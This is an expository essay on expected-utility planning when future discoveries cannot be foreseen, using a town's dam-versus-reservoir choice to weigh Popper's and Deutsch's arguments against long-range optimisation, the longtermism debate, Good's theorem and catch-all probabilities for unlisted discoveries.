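# Planning and utility maximisation when future discoveries cannot be foreseen

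## Choosing by a predicted outcome

Decision theory studies how a person, a firm or a government should choose when nobody knows how things will turn out. Its orthodox rule is to list what could happen, give each possibility a probability and a value, and choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), this is the standard approach in economics and policy analysis, even for catastrophic risks. Many of these decisions have effects that last for decades, and in that time people learn things they could not have described at the outset. They invent new options, find that old ones do harm, and change their minds about what they want. The philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch hold that this growth of knowledge makes much of the distant future unpredictable. Others reply that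 the rule can allow for surprises, perhaps with some changes. Much of the dispute is about what the rule needs as input.

### Expected utility

Suppose a town must plan its water supply for the next 40 years. Its options are a large dam and a small reservoir that it can extend later. The town cannot control whether demand for water will be high or low, and decision theorists call these two possibilities states. Each option has an outcome in each state, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how good the town judges it to be.

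| | High demand (probability 0.6) | Low demand (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| Small reservoir | 70 | 50 | 62 |

The expected utility of an option is the sum, over the possible states, of each state's probability times the value of the outcome the option has in it:

EU(option) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the option in that state)

For the dam this gives 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, and for the reservoir 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62, so the dam is better by 6. The two options would tie if high and low demand were equally likely, and the reservoir would be better if low demand were more likely. The calculation assumes that the town's choice doesn't affect demand. If a big dam would attract industries that use a lot of water, the dam would need its own probabilities of high and low demand.

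Utilities must represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If staying dry with an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without an umbrella 10, then taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The only change of scale that never affects the choice is to multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant to each.

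Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to set the distances between utilities. On the town's scale, the reservoir has a utility of 70 under high demand. This means the town is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 62.5 percent chance of the best outcome in the table (100) and a 37.5 percent chance of the worst (20). People can make such comparisons only between outcomes they have thought of, so an outcome that nobody has imagined has no place on the scale yet.

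One argument for following the rule is that over many independent gambles of the same kind, the average gain is very likely to come close to the expected value. This gives little reason to follow it to a town that will build only one dam. The more influential argument rests on representation theorems. These prove that if a chooser's preferences over a rich enough set of options satisfy certain consistency conditions, they match the ranking by expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. One condition is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The theorems concern the consistency of a chooser's judgements, which can be perfect even if the list of possibilities has major omissions. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, starts from the problem that the standard theory applies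 only once somebody has supplied this list.

### Sequences of choices

Each of the reservoir's two values depends on a later decision. Suppose the town learns in year 15 whether demand is high, and can then extend the reservoir or leave it. Under high demand, extending gives 70 and leaving it gives 40. Under low demand, extending gives 30, because the town pays for capacity it does not use, and leaving it gives 50. Decision theorists draw such a problem as a tree, with a fork for each choice and each piece of news, and solve it by working backwards from the final outcomes. In year 15 the town would extend under high demand, for a value of 70, and leave the reservoir alone under low demand, for a value of 50. The expected value today is therefore 62. If the town had to commit today to extending regardless of demand, the expected value would be only 54.

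Maximising expected utility therefore does not commit a planner to a fixed plan. An option's expected utility can include the value of the later choices it leaves open, provided that those choices are in the planner's decision tree.

The solution to a tree is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the planner might reach. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) uses the most common general form of such problems, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The paper scores a policy by its expected reward over T steps, divided by T. T is the horizon, which is how far ahead the planner counts consequences (40 years for the town).

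A planner who looks ahead only to a fixed horizon still has to estimate the value of whatever lies beyond it. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2026), the economist Peter Hammond considers decision trees that stop early, and puts at each cut an estimate of what the missing branches would have been worth. Chess programs do much the same when they score a position that they cannot play out to the end. The town needs such an estimate for a 40-year-old dam, which may have decades of service left or a costly demolition ahead.

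Many planners also give distant years less weight. A discount factor is a number below 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward, so that with a yearly factor d a benefit r in t years' time counts as dᵗ × r. At a factor of 0.97, a benefit 40 years off counts for about 30 percent of its face value. At 0.90 it counts for about 1.5 percent. (The town's figures of 100, 20, 70 and 50 are totals with any discounting already done.)

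The discount factor also affects how much a plan is exposed to later discoveries. If the water supply yields the same benefit every year, the last 25 of the 40 years carry about 48 percent of the total weight at a factor of 0.97 and about 19 percent at 0.90. The lower factor makes the choice less sensitive to what people learn after year 15, but only because the town has decided to care less about those years, and it does not improve the town's forecasts for them.

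### Uncertainty, unawareness and misspecification

The town does not know whether demand will be high or low. This is uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several listed possibilities is true. The town expresses it with the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and revises them in an orderly way as evidence arrives. If young families start moving in, it raises one probability and lowers the other by the same amount.

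Unawareness means that a relevant possibility is missing from the list altogether, which differs from giving it a tiny probability. A state with a probability of 0.001 already has a column in the table, and the town can say what evidence would raise that probability. The standard rule for learning from evidence cannot add a column for a state that nobody listed, because it only moves probability among possibilities that already have some.

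Steele and Stefánsson discuss Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some people thought imported coal was a workable alternative. The decision-makers did not know that hydropower affects the climate less than coal, which is one of the best reasons to prefer it, and they presumably had no idea of wind or solar power on today's scale. Still, they arguably made the right choice. In another example from the book, a conservationist considers releasing a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and lists two states, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it does not. The list leaves out the possibility that the moth itself becomes a pest. When Australia released such a moth in the 1920s, it destroyed the cactus, but some of the country's other biological controls ended badly.

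Steele and Stefánsson's notion of limited awareness covers anything that a person could not factor into a decision at the time, including things she had merely forgotten. The sense of discovery that matters for long-range planning is narrower, covering only new knowledge that the planner could not have described when choosing. A checklist can remind her of something she forgot, but it can't include a concept that nobody has yet. The Icelandic case falls somewhere in between, because scientists had described the greenhouse effect in the nineteenth century but few people had heard of it.

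A planner may also know that the list is incomplete without knowing what is missing, which is called awareness of unawareness. Halpern and colleagues give the example of somebody looking for a proof of a famous conjecture, who may know that the proof would bring a high payoff but not what the proof is. A planner can represent such a gap with a catch-all, a single entry for "something not listed" that has its own probability and value. Formal models of unawareness differ on whether anyone can sensibly assign those two numbers. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) find similar ideas under the names "unforeseen contingencies" and "unknowledge" in economics, the "small worlds problem" in decision theory and "state space uncertainty" in philosophy.

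Model misspecification means that the true process is not among the models the planner considers. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) defines it as the data following a different distribution from the one the model implies. Suppose the town's engineers consider only steady growth in demand, at 1 percent or 3 percent a year, but real demand will climb for 20 years and then fall as factories close. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) recounts that inference with a wrong model leads to a "pseudo-true" parameter, the one whose predicted distribution is closest to the real one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch. More data would therefore not correct the engineers' mistake, but would lead them to trust whichever of the two growth rates fits the record better, even though both are wrong.

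Misspecification and unawareness overlap, but a planner can have either problem without the other. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) concerns people who deliberately use simplified models and fear that none of them is correct. Such engineers might know about the factory closures but leave them out to keep the arithmetic manageable. A town that has never heard of desalination may perfectly forecast demand and the performance of both dam and reservoir, but its list of options is still too short.

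Hammond thinks that neither term goes far enough. He argues that theories of both typically assume one universal set of states, large enough to hold any model the planner might ever consider, even if the planner sees only part of it. He instead lets the tree grow in ways that no single model could describe beforehand. The formal theories disagree on several points, including whether such a set exists for an outside analyst, if not for the town.

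### What a discovery can change

The dam's lead of 6 depends on the options, the predicted outcomes and the values the town gives those outcomes. A later discovery can change any of these.

Suppose somebody invents cheap desalination in year 15. A town with the small reservoir can then build a desalination plant instead of the extension, which raises its outcomes to, say, 90 under high demand and 60 under low. The reservoir would have been worth 78, while the dam stays at 68 because a town with ample water has little use for the plant. Every number in the original table was correct, but the town still chose the worse option because its decision tree had no branch for the invention. Hammond gives a similar example of savers, who may spend the money they put aside today on goods that nobody has invented yet.

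The dam may also turn out to do harm that nobody suspected. The options are then unchanged, but the entries in the dam's row were too high. If the harm lowers the entries for high and low demand by the same amount, any reduction above 6 makes the reservoir the better choice. Hammond describes an agency that plans to deepen a village well. It works out the cost of the drilling and the pump and the effect on local prices, and only then notices that the extra pumping could lower the water table under neighbouring villages. Because the agency notices this risk before it drills, it can still commission a groundwater survey, which the town cannot do for a harm that nobody has thought to look for.

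The dam may also perform exactly as forecast while the residents come to prize a free-flowing river. If this change lowers the utility of each of the dam's outcomes by 15, its expected utility falls to 53. The measure of success has changed, even though the predictions about water and demand were correct. The formula uses only one such measure at a time, and it doesn't settle whether the town should have used the values it held when it chose or the ones its residents would hold later. Steele and Stefánsson leave this problem to others and take a planner's basic ends as given. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* likewise assumes that the quantity of interest stays well defined when the model is wrong, but a change of values can alter which quantity is of interest.

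These discoveries might or might not favour the reservoir. Engineers might find a way to draw far more power from the dam, and residents might grow fond of the lake. So the town cannot correct for discoveries simply by lowering its estimate of the dam's value, unless it has some reason to think that they tend to count against the dam.

### Three readings of the claim

People who call this kind of planning defective may mean that it is logically impossible. To know what the reservoir will be worth in year 30, the town would have to know what people will have invented by then, and anyone who could fully describe an invention today would already have made it. If this is right, faster computers and more data would not help. But the town needs only a number for each option, not a prediction of the invention, so these critics still have to show that numbers like 68 and 62 cannot mean what the rule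 requires them to mean.

A more modest objection is that such planning is unreliable in practice. On this view, the town can do the calculation, but over long horizons the options that score highest turn out worse than those it would have chosen by another method. This claim is empirical and a matter of degree. It might hold for 40-year plans but not four-year ones, or for electronics but not water mains. The size of the lead also matters, since a lead of 6 may be meaningless even when a lead of 40 would survive most surprises.

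The remaining objection is that expected utility is the wrong standard of rational choice. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* treats maximising expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself. A council that follows a rule of thumb such as "build small and extend" can therefore meet the standard without calculating expected utilities. A poor record for explicit calculation does not refute the standard, since it may show only that towns should pursue the highest expected utility by other means. A critic of the standard must argue that a town which knows its list of options is incomplete should not even be looking for the one with the highest expected utility on that list, and must then say what the town should look for instead.

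The following sections examine all three objections. They use arguments and theorems to assess whether prediction is impossible, forecasting records and experiments to assess how reliable it is, and rival rules of choice to assess the standard itself.

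## The case that growing knowledge defeats long-range optimisation

Popper argued against historicism, his name for the view that social science exists mainly to predict history and can do so by finding the laws or trends behind it. Marxism was his chief example, since many Marxists believed that economic laws guaranteed the fall of capitalism. O'Hear (2024), in *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism*, writes that Popper had a political motive, which was to remove the intellectual support for revolutionaries who claimed to be clearing obstacles from the path of history. Popper had once been drawn to this reasoning himself, believing that if socialism had to come, everyone had a duty to help bring it about.

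### Popper's argument and its limit

The argument that later writers turned against long-range planning appears in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. It has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
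4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science of historical development to match theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism fails, because its basic aim is to build such a science.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation because population was outgrowing its resources. Malthus relied on the best knowledge of his day, but he could not have known what people would later learn about producing food, managing land and controlling population.

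Popper immediately limited his conclusion to forecasts of historical developments "to the extent to which they may be influenced" by growing knowledge. Economists, for example, can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. His argument does not rule out forecasts like the one in McDonough's example, where an economist who knows the state of the American economy in detail predicts that a particular set of tax cuts will bring growth of 2 to 3 percent over the next year.

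The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains the distinction behind this exemption. Most predictions in natural science are conditional and have the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". An unconditional prophecy has the form "Y will take place". Astronomers can forecast an eclipse unconditionally because they combine conditional laws with evidence that the conditions hold, and because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Popper denied that modern society has any of these properties.

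### Why nobody can foretell their own discoveries

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge. Popper found this convincing in itself, reasoning that people cannot know today what they will learn only tomorrow. But he accepted that this was not a logical proof, as the blogger naimisha_forest points out in *Can we predict the future course of history?*. He published the proof in his 1982 book *The Open Universe*. According to Masrani in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Popper credited the technique there to a personal communication from the mathematician Alan Turing in about 1950.

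Popper set out to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Suppose a machine has the correct laws of nature, perfect data and a perfect memory, and is asked at noon for a full description of its own state at one o'clock. It must first describe its state at noon, because every prediction starts from initial conditions. It must then work out everything it will do in the next hour, which consists largely of calculating this prediction. Each step takes time, and the description has to cover every step. The machine therefore can't finish before one o'clock, when the description is no longer a prediction. Popper extended the result to societies, which cannot scientifically predict their own future knowledge.

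Popper also tried to rule out some ways around the proof. A society might keep a forecast of its discoveries secret, so that the forecast could not influence them. But whether people keep the secret depends on what they learn in the meantime, so the forecaster would have to know that already. Somebody might instead predict only the shapes of the letters in a future scientific paper, without understanding them. Anyone who could do this could write the letters down today, and the paper would then already exist. An outsider who forecasts other people's discoveries faces no such contradiction, but would need to know nearly everything relevant that those people know, which Popper considered beyond human ability.

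Other philosophers found a simpler case, a machine that prints 1 when shown the prediction "0" and prints 0 when shown the prediction "1". Every prediction shown to the machine will be false, even if the forecaster knows exactly how it works. But an observer who keeps their prediction from the machine can predict its output perfectly. In a paper on free will, Takacs likewise holds that an agent cannot predict its own future states even if its behaviour is entirely deterministic. In these cases, prediction fails because the forecaster is part of the system, not because the system is random.

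These results are narrower than Popper's conclusion about history might suggest. They rule out a system making a complete and exact forecast of itself, but not a partial one, and they do not concern probabilities. A town council cannot deduce the minutes of a meeting it will hold in ten years, but it may still have good reason to think it will discuss water there.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre reached a similar conclusion in *After Virtue*, with an argument that doesn't involve machines. In a passage that Masrani quotes, a man in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the man describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so no one else is going to. MacIntyre argues that a person cannot predict a radically new concept without already having it.

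His argument applies to concepts that are new in this radical sense. People can often describe what an invention will do long before they know how to make it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* notes that some people foresaw television at the beginning of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. The town could foresee cheap desalination as "a way to get fresh water from the sea at low cost", and its planners may need no more detail than that.

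The same article makes a more basic objection. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then by definition nobody has any of it now, but this does not establish that there will be any such knowledge or that it will matter. By the same reasoning, a professor could tell a class that they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know the answers they don't know. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will very probably influence history, but denies that Popper can prove this by logic.

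Most of the practical worry remains despite this objection, since few people expect discovery to stop. But the objection shows that Popper needs some historical evidence as well as logic. To reach a conclusion about the future, he must assume that knowledge will keep growing and influencing events, which is itself a broad forecast based on the past.

### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch, who works at Oxford and helped found quantum computing, applies Popper's argument to decisions. He told the interviewer Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that nobody trying to forecast energy production in 1900 would have included nuclear power. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could produce energy. Even if a forecaster had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming, they might have wrongly concluded that people would soon need far less fossil fuel and that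 carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere. They could not have known that an environmental movement would later stigmatise nuclear energy.

Deutsch draws the line between prediction and prophecy in a different place from Popper. For him, a legitimate prediction relies on a good explanation, one that is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is supposed to explain. A prophecy is an attempt to know what nobody can yet know. He admires an argument in Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. The argument, which does not extend any trend, is that icebergs come from glaciers, glaciers form on land, and there are far more icebergs in the south, so there must be a southern continent.

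Even predicting the orbit of Mars requires assuming that people will leave the planet alone. Deutsch considers this assumption reasonable because no one could move Mars without extreme changes in the human condition. He would not assume the same about the atmosphere, which people already affect.

In a talk at Oxford in 2011, he argued that planners cannot calculate expected utility where new ideas will intervene, because they do not know the possible outcomes, the steps that lead to them or the options people will have along the way. Assigning probabilities would not help, he argued, because the concept of probability has no valid use there. The number of bullets and chambers determines the odds in Russian roulette, but nothing comparable determines the odds for a civilisation whose future depends on ideas nobody has had yet.

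The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that humanity has about a one in six chance of suffering an existential catastrophe, such as extinction, in the next hundred years. When Walker asked whether such estimates should help set priorities, Deutsch answered "absolutely not". He accepted that astronomers can calculate the chance that a body from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, because good explanations yield that probability. But he thinks they cannot estimate the chance for objects from the Oort cloud, a distant region of comets, or from elsewhere in the galaxy.

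Deutsch accepts Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, and told Walker that he was not aware of any quarrel with Bayesian decision theory. He objects to Bayesian epistemology, which treats the growth of knowledge as a matter of raising one's degree of belief in true theories. This position is hard to reconcile with the Oxford talk, unless he objects only to expected utilities based on unexplained probabilities. On that reading, the town may use its 0.6 probability of high demand if it understands what drives demand, but not if the engineers merely wrote down how confident they felt.

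Deutsch adds that prophecies lean towards bad outcomes, because forecasters can see a problem coming but not a solution that nobody has invented. This causes trouble for his own position. If planners know that forecasts are generally too gloomy, they should raise them until they no longer expect to be wrong in either direction. Claiming to know the bias therefore means claiming to know something about the effects of unseen discoveries, and Deutsch denies that anyone can have such knowledge in the form of probabilities.

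### Piecemeal reform and error correction

Popper thought that large-scale social planning was misguided because planners must allow for knowledge that nobody has yet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recommended "piecemeal social engineering" instead. Reformers pursue one specific goal at a time, look for unintended harm and adjust the policy when they find any. They start from problems that most people recognise rather than from a design for an ideal society. Popper modelled this approach on how scientists test theories. He also thought that governments should concentrate on reducing misery and leave the pursuit of happiness to individuals.

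A town that took this advice might repair its leaking pipes and build the small reservoir, then review the results after a few years. If it built the dam instead, it would spend most of the money before it could learn from any mistake.

Deutsch puts more weight on the creation of knowledge itself. He argues that a little more knowledge, for instance about hygiene or irrigation, would have saved every past civilisation that collapsed. He considers fundamental knowledge especially useful because it can protect people from dangers they have not identified. He therefore rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball means the end of civilisation. Deutsch replies that each white ball reduces the number of black ones, because every useful discovery makes people more resilient. He thinks people should draw faster, not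 slow down as the analogy suggests.

Piecemeal reform still requires prediction. Popper wrote that reformers learn by comparing the results they get with the results they expected, so they learn little from a reform if they had no definite expectations. The method relies on shorter-range forecasts and limits the damage when they are wrong. It works best when mistakes show up early and people can undo them. It is less suited to harms that take 60 years to appear, or to projects such as flooding a valley, which are largely irreversible.

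Deutsch prefers rapid growth of knowledge to slow growth because of where he thinks each will lead, so his preference is also a judgement about long-run results. He would say that he relies on an explanation and not on a probability. But he makes this judgement without claiming to know what people will discover, which shows that he thinks people can compare long-run policies without that knowledge.

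### The dispute over longtermism

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most when people decide what to do now. Its supporters often argue from expected value. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, gives six scenarios for how many centuries lie ahead and how many lives each century will contain. The smallest has 10⁴ centuries with 10¹⁰ lives in each, or 10¹⁴ lives in all. The largest, with digital minds spread across the Milky Way, has 10⁴⁵ lives. Even in the smallest scenario, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 lives in expectation.

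Masrani regards these figures as the kind of historical prophecy that Popper refuted. He argues that the multiplication assumes a trend will continue without limit, and that offering six scenarios repeats the mistake in each. In his view, longtermists are wrong to think that stating their predictions as expected values frees them from the charge of historicism.

Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had replied to an earlier version of this criticism. He pointed out that astronomers and climate scientists make some successful long-run predictions. He doubted that longtermists need the kind of prediction that Popper ruled out, and asked why they could not rely on the conditional kind that Popper allowed.

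Daniel then turned to climate policy. By 2100, people will know much more about batteries, carbon capture and ways to adapt to a warmer climate, and in Popper's sense nobody can predict what they will learn. That does not mean governments should do nothing about climate change. For Daniel, forecasting the risks of advanced AI is harder than forecasting the climate, but it is the same kind of problem. He also argued that planners cannot avoid the vaguer questions about future technology and politics, because the harm from a given amount of warming will depend on both.

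Masrani answered that the two problems differ in kind, because climate forecasts use laws and forecasts about AI use trends. Laws hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. Climate scientists rely on the greenhouse effect and on the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, according to which warmer air can hold more water vapour. A trend, such as the growth of computing power, can stop or reverse at any time. Nobody should expect a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two to be fifty feet tall at age fifty.

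This contrast is less sharp than Masrani suggests. Physical laws help scientists estimate how much the Earth will warm for a given rise in greenhouse gases, but scientists cannot use them to predict how much gas people will emit, which depends on inventions and politics. A forecast for 2100 therefore also needs an assumption about human behaviour. Masrani trusts only the more modest claims of climate science. He cites a 2008 survey in which 94 percent of climate scientists agreed that climate change was under way, but only 19 percent thought that models did a good job of projecting sea levels 50 years ahead.

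Even so, the laws are enough to rank some policies. A smaller rise in carbon dioxide causes less warming than a larger one, other things being equal, so a government has a reason to cut emissions without predicting which batteries people will invent. Masrani asks what comparable laws support the predictions of longtermists. Daniel's main example was that if the trend in computing power continued, one could predict when a computer as powerful as a brain would reach a given price. This prediction does not connect a choice made today to the state of humanity thousands of years from now.

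Both men also cite *The Population Bomb*, which wrongly forecast famines in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth*, which in 1972 projected a collapse within a century if growth trends continued. Masrani thinks their authors treated trends as laws. Daniel thinks they planned around only the parts of the future that seemed well defined. These diagnoses are similar, because extending the trends meant assuming that nobody would invent a way out. They disagree about the remedy. Daniel would add rough estimates for new technology, while Masrani would not forecast so far ahead.

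### Whether unpredictable discoveries prevent ranking

The town does not need to know what people will discover in order to rank its two options. It needs some idea of whether discoveries will reverse the order. The dam leads the small reservoir by 6. If a discovery adds *a* to the dam's expected utility and *b* to the reservoir's, the reservoir becomes the better choice only if

b − a > 6

In the earlier example, cheap desalination added 16 to the reservoir and nothing to the dam, which reversed their order. A cheaper way to purify water might add 20 to both, leaving the dam 6 ahead. The town may have evidence about whether a discovery would change the order even if it cannot describe the discovery. For example, a town deciding whether to mend its only water main can be confident that few discoveries would make it better to let the main leak. Iceland's choice of hydropower in 1904 arguably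 remained a good one after later discoveries.

So the fact that nobody can know the content of a future discovery does not mean that nobody can rank options by their results. Philosophers have found similar gaps in Popper's argument about history. Mises Wire notes that people who cannot foresee every important development may still foresee some. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper had not shown that laws of social development do not exist or cannot be known.

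Brett Hall, another admirer of Popper who hosts a podcast on Deutsch's ideas, claimed that all predictions involving people are prophecies. Masrani later replied in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* that people predict each other's behaviour all the time. He can predict that his landlord will be upset if he stops paying rent, and economists can predict how buyers respond to prices. He noted that Popper's conclusion covers only the future course of human history.

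He also argued that predictions about people cannot all be false, because anyone could then reverse a false prediction to get a true one. This is correct but gives a planner little help, because Hall could accept that some predictions come true and still deny that anyone can tell in advance which ones. Masrani concedes that we find out only by making predictions and checking them. The town must choose before it can check, so the everyday success of forecasts like the one about the landlord helps it more than this argument does.

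Masrani accepts economic forecasts that concern specific events under specific conditions and that others can check. His example is a prediction the economist Javier Milei made before he became president of Argentina. Milei said that if the country lifted its currency controls without a strong boost to confidence, inflation would rise to 150 percent in the better case and could reach around 450 percent in the worse one. The town can make similar forecasts for the first few years of its water supply. By year 35, the relevant conditions will include discoveries that the town cannot list in advance. It can still predict what the dam will do if nothing important changes, but it has little reason to expect that condition to hold.

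Deutsch could therefore accept that rankings are sometimes possible and still object to the town's calculation. He would ask what supports its estimate of *b − a*. The town can explain its estimate for desalination, since a town with ample water has little use for it. It may have no explanation to support an estimate for a discovery that nobody can describe, and Deutsch would then reject any probability it assigned. This objection depends on his view of when a probability is legitimate. Popper's proof does not support that view, because it concerns exact predictions that a system makes about itself.

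In the original exchange about longtermism, one commenter said that people can assign probabilities to future knowledge, since anyone about to toss a coin can give a 50 percent chance that they will soon know it landed heads. Masrani answered that this predicts only that they will have some knowledge, not what the knowledge will be. Daniel replied that people would expect to learn the result whatever the odds were, so by giving 50 percent they also predict something about what they will learn. Daniel is right about the coin, but both possible results are known before the toss. The example therefore concerns uncertainty and does not show that people can give such odds under unawareness.

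## The case that expected utility can allow for the unforeseen

Calculating expected utility requires a probability and a value for each outcome, but no account of the steps that lead to it. Defenders of expected utility argue that the growth of knowledge mostly makes the steps unpredictable, and that planners can often still judge the outcomes. They also propose ways to assign a probability and a value to discoveries that nobody can describe.

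### Predicting results without predicting steps

A beginner who plays chess against a strong program cannot predict its moves. If she could, she would play at least as well as the program. She can still be almost certain that it will win. The forum post *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* uses this example against Deutsch's Oxford talk and traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Deutsch objected that planners do not know the steps or the options ahead, but the beginner can give sensible odds on the game without knowing either.

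She can do so because she knows what the program is built to do and how reliably it does it. A taxi passenger likewise expects to reach the airport without knowing the route, because the driver will go around any closed road. The town can make some predictions of this kind. People who run short of water look hard for more, so the town can be more confident that its residents will have drinking water in year 35 than it can be about where that water will come from.

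However, the rules of chess allow only a win, a loss or a draw, so the beginner knows every possible result before the first move, though not which one will occur. The program also aims to win, whereas inventors do not aim to make the dam better than the reservoir or the reverse. The town therefore cannot work out which one to build from knowing that somebody will solve water shortages. Deutsch could also accept the chess example, because there is a good explanation of why the program wins, and he would say that few long-range forecasts have one.

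### Good's theorem

Expected utility also gives planners a reason to learn before they act. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct relative to their evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes several forerunners, including a similar result that Ramsey proved in an unpublished note and a related argument that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931.

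For example, the town's reservoir is worth 62 if the town learns the level of demand before deciding whether to extend it, but only 54 if the town must decide today, so the information is worth 8.

For the general proof, suppose a chooser has acts A₁, A₂ and so on, and can make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which will occur. EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) is the expected utility of an act once she has seen result Eₖ. Her two options are then worth:

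EU(choose now) = maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

EU(look first) = Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

Let A* be the best act if she chooses now. A* is still available whatever result she sees, so the best act at that point is at least as good as A*. Looking first is therefore at least as good, on average over all the results, as doing A* immediately. It is strictly better if some result with positive probability would make another act better than A*.

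Even inconclusive evidence can raise expected utility. Suppose a free survey has an 80 percent chance of showing population growth if demand will be high, and a 20 percent chance if demand will be low. The town would build the dam if the survey showed growth and the reservoir if it did not. With the survey, the town's expected utility would be 74, compared with 68 for building the dam without it.

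The theorem assumes that the evidence is free, that the choice of act does not affect which state is true, and that the probabilities meet some technical conditions (London and Mohseni 2025, *Learning the Value of Value Learning*). It also assumes that the chooser expects to revise her probabilities by the standard rule and then maximise expected utility (Schwarz, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*). Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise probabilities.

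Evidence must also leave the value of each act unchanged. Schwarz gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can find out for free who the villain is. Knowing this would spoil the novel, so she does better to choose without it. In another of his examples, a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she expects a player to choose. A player who chooses unaided can expect to get the dollar. If he reads a note that names the right box 90 percent of the time, he will follow it, and his expected winnings fall to 90 cents. (This result assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they cause.)

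The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that other people may also react to the evidence. If the town's survey is public and shows growth, landowners in the valley may raise their prices.

For long-range planning, the most serious limitation is that the chooser must be able to list every possible result of the observation, and the discoveries that matter here are not on that list. Part of the reasoning still applies, because if a discovery only adds an option, the best option available is at least as good as before. The town can therefore expect such discoveries to help, whatever they turn out to be, but it can't tell whether they would help more if it had a dam or a reservoir.

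Good's theorem also makes Popper's advice to take small steps and learn from them look less like an alternative to expected utility. A planner who maximises expected utility will follow that advice whenever the expected benefit of learning outweighs the expected loss from delay.

### A catch-all for undescribed discoveries

London and Mohseni suggest representing all the acts nobody has thought of by a single catch-all, which people split into separate acts as they discover them. The town can treat outcomes similarly. Suppose it gives a probability q to "a discovery not listed", and judges that the reservoir would be worth 120 and the dam 70 if one occurred. Otherwise, the original figures of 62 and 68 apply.

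EU(dam) = 68(1 − q) + 70q = 68 + 2q

EU(reservoir) = 62(1 − q) + 120q = 62 + 58q

The reservoir is better when 56q is greater than 6, which means q must be above 6/56, or about 10.7 percent. At 20 percent, it leads 73.6 to 68.4. The town can thus allow for an unforeseen discovery, and even change its decision because of one, without describing it.

But the town might have equally good reason to expect discoveries that favour the dam. Suppose half of q goes to discoveries that make the dam worth 120 and the reservoir 70. If a discovery occurs, each option is then worth 95 on average, and the difference between them is:

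EU(dam) − EU(reservoir) = 6(1 − q)

The dam stays ahead for every q below 1, though its lead shrinks as q rises. The town would make the same choice if it had never thought about discoveries. If this symmetry holds, Popper and Deutsch's claim that discoveries are unpredictable, even if true, gives the town no reason to change its ranking.

The symmetry does not have to fail by much, however. If s is the share of q that goes to discoveries favouring the reservoir, the two options tie when:

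s = 0.5 + 0.06 × (1 − q)/q

| Probability of a discovery (q) | Share favouring the reservoir at which the options tie (s) |
|---|---|
| 10.7% | 100% |
| 20% | 74% |
| 30% | 64% |
| 50% | 56% |

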